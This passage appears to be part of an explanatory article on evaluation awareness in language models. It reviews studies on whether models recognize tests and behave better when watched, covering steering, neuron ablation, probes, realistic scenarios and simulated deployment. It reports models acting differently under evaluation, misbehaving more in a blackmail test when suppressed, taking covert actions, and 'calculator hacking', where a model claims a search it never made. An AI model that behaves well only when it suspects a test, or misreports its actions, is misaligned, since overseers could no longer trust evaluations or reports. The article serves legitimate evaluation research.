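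The scenario itself may be a common cause, since a crude one with a cartoonish villain makes it easy for a model both to suspect a test and to refuse. Anthropic notes that the scenarios in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test would mostly have looked suspicious to a human reader too. Comparing runs of a single scenario removes this confounder, but the runs still differ in their sampled reasoning. If the model happens to examine the situation carefully in one run, it may be more likely both to mention a test and to act honestly, even if neither causes the other.

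Some evidence also suggests that recognition doesn't explain all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. The blogger Zvi points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved on parts of the evaluation that could easily have occurred in real use. Anthropic found no major disagreement between its tests and its pilot use of the model, in which a monitor checked about 10% of the actions taken in Claude Code. But most of that use was ordinary engineering, which would rarely have prompted the behavior that the extreme scenarios test for.

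### Editing the cues

Editing the prompt can change whether a model recognizes a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which direct a model's attention to its own thinking, eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. However, telling a model to reflect on its goals might also make it pursue them harder. If so, removing the instruction would also change the model's behavior independently of whether it recognizes the test, which violates condition 3.

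Adding a statement about the setting leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, but the effect depends on the wording. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the sign § to its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. It did so on 99.7% of MMLU's exam questions. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated cut the rate to 0.1%, but telling it that it was in deployment left the rate at 98.3%. The two statements are not equivalent, because a deployed model can also be under evaluation.

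According to Donnelly and colleagues, Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's written reasoning and found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often the model took covert actions. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which similar edits had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models. Editing written reasoning may therefore change behavior in some models and not others. Even after the edits, a model may still recognize that it is being tested without writing so.

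### Steering a model away from recognition

Steering changes the model's internal representation of whether it is being evaluated. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) used a model trained to write type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. They found a direction for evaluation by contrasting prompts in which the model is told it is talking to a real user with prompts in which it is told it is talking to an AI evaluator. When they steered the model toward deployment, it wrote fewer type hints, even if the prompt still contained a cue that it was being evaluated.

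This is a useful check on the method because the researchers knew how the model was supposed to behave in each setting. Steering is also unlikely to have affected type hints through concepts of caution or harm, which have little to do with them. But the researchers deliberately trained this difference in behavior into the model, and differences that arise in normal training may be harder to remove.

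According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and became active in a blackmail test. When Anthropic used steering to suppress them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

The result is consistent with the worry that the model had misbehaved less because it recognized the test. But a model also needs to represent suspicious content in ordinary use, for example to detect a fraudulent email. Suppressing that representation could make the model less careful everywhere, in which case the rise in misbehavior would overstate the effect of recognizing a test.

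Strong steering can itself damage a model's output. Heidari and colleagues found that it sometimes made Qwen3-32B return nothing. The usual control for this damage is to steer with a random vector. Suppose that steering a model away from recognizing tests raises misbehavior from 3% to 7%, and that random vectors of the same size raise it from 3% to 4%. If the general disturbance simply adds to the specific effect, the chosen direction accounts for 3 of the 4 percentage points.

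However, a vector for evaluation may also point toward a concept such as refusal, which a random vector will rarely do. The control therefore rules out general damage but not an overlap with refusal. A useful further control would be to apply the same vector to harmful requests that give no sign of a test. If the model also refuses fewer of these, the vector probably affects refusal directly.

### What does the intervention change besides awareness?

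Feng and colleagues measured this overlap in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They looked for neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average value from the rest of the reasoning. Across the models and benchmarks in their main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs mentioned a test before the change, and at most 1.4% did with 5,000 neurons fixed. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

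Refusals of harmful requests fell as well. To see whether this was because the model no longer mentioned being tested, Feng and colleagues looked only at questions where QwQ-32B had not mentioned a test with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.

They next repeated the intervention but preserved each layer's original output along a direction associated with refusal. Comparing the two versions allowed them to divide the fall in refusals:

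| Route from the neurons to refusal | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Loss of words about a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons' output along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The share in the first row could not be distinguished from zero, so the words themselves had little influence. Deleting them from a model's reasoning would therefore not have shown how the model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test.

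The middle row is harder to interpret. If the neurons push toward refusal because the model has recognized a test, the push is part of the effect of recognition. If they push toward refusal whenever a request looks dangerous, the push is a side effect of the intervention. The experiment shows that the same neurons carry both signals, but not which explanation is right. An evaluator needs to know this to decide whether to preserve the push when she estimates behavior in deployment.

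### Does awareness always make a model behave better?

The direction of the effect may depend on what a model takes the test to be about. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of ability than when it treated them as tests of safety. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that suppressing all awareness of being tested could raise compliance on some prompts and lower it on others, leaving little change in the average. Donnelly and colleagues also cite steering experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the direction of the effect differed between models.

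Other results point to small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic also reported that the effects on its behavior had so far been modest. An evaluator has to measure the effect of awareness for each model and each kind of misbehavior rather than assume a standard correction.

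### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

A model can still behave differently in evaluations after every mention of a test is removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write more type hints in evaluations, and resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluations, and a smaller model 65.3 points more often. By contrast, *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* found that models trained by Hua and colleagues mentioned nearly all of their awareness by default, but much less of it when told to answer without reasoning. Reading the reasoning may therefore be enough to detect awareness in some models, but this needs checking for each one.

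Probes could in principle detect when a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. In the six open models that Heidari and colleagues studied, a probe at its best layer separated test prompts from real ones fairly well. But the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its response. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation between the two was no higher than the correlation obtained with a random direction.

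A probe may also be detecting a prompt's format rather than the model's awareness of being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that a standard probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in the format of a benchmark. The error fell to 7.2% for a probe trained on pairs that separated format from context. But neither probe classified prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests, so the better probe may still miss the cases that matter most for safety.

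Donnelly and colleagues used the model that adds a § to check methods for detecting test awareness, because the sign shows which prompts the model classified as tests. They had also trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods on the model's activations from before the sign appeared. The best method in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, where guessing would score 0.5. The sign mainly followed exam-like formats and seldom appeared on harmful requests. Even for these conspicuous cues, current detectors are too weak for an evaluator to rule out that a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

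### Making tests more realistic

If a model can't tell a test from ordinary use, there is no awareness of being tested to remove. Anthropic's automated tests of Sonnet 4.5 included a filter that rejected needlessly implausible scenarios. Without it, the model's scores for evaluation awareness were about 25% higher. Even with such filtering, the model refused or remarked on a suspected test in about 13% of transcripts.

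Rewriting a scenario can also change how tempting it is. Suppose the rewriting lowers the share of tests the model recognizes from 60% to 10%, and the measured misbehavior stays at 3%. Perhaps recognition never affected the model, or perhaps it did, but the new scenarios are less tempting and lowered misbehavior in unrecognized tests from 6% to about 3.2%. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that it is in a test, in both the old and new versions. If recognition matters, telling the model should lower misbehavior in the new scenarios.

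### Tests built from real usage

Williams and colleagues test a new model, *X*, on real conversations instead of written scenarios. They take conversations that users had with an older model, *Y*, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have *X* write the next response. A separate model then grades the responses for known kinds of misbehavior. They use the resulting rate, *r*(*X* → *Y*), to forecast *r*(*X*), the rate after *X* is released, and can check the forecast later with the same grader. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has started using the method before releases.

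The model showed much less awareness of being tested in the simulated conversations than in traditional tests. On all three of the study's measures of this awareness, the rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. In traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

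Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare the two methods, the simulation was right 92% of the time and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time.

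The simulation was less good at forecasting the rates themselves. In a preplanned test on GPT-5.4, it did not beat the simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release. It made one very large error on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2.

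They located the error by changing one part of the comparison at a time:

| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | What differs |
|---|---|
| Simulation on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on GPT-5.4's own | Only the conversations |
| Simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and real use | The software and tools around the model |
| Simulation on GPT-5.2's conversations, and real use | Both |

The largest errors came mainly from the software and tools. If these had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the conversations from the older model were a reasonable substitute, although users had written their messages in response to that model's answers. A much more capable model might attract different requests, and the method would not show how the model handles them.

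Tools make agents especially hard to test, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. With only the basic simulator, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had copies of the code, past tool responses and other aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

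The method also needs private data. OpenAI used only conversations that users had allowed it to use for improving models. It excluded business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not hold for those uses. Outsiders can start from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

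### Measuring in deployment

After release, an operator can measure misbehavior directly in real use. If she assigns two versions at random, she can also estimate how the change between them affects misbehavior there. She doesn't have to assume that a test resembles ordinary use, but real users bear the risk, and she still depends on a grader that may miss deception.

She needs more conversations when the misbehavior is rarer. If one version misbehaves 35 times per 100,000 conversations and the other 70 times, about 34,000 conversations with each are enough for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the rates are one and two per 10 million, she would need about 120 million conversations with each. A simulation before release has the same difficulty, since 1 million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including even one failure that happens once in 10 million.

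Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling real conversations in which serious failures seem likely, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. This needs fewer conversations and keeps the prompts realistic. But old conversations can't reveal failures that depend on abilities or tools the earlier model didn't have. Evaluators still have to construct scenarios to find those failures, and the model may recognize the scenarios as tests.
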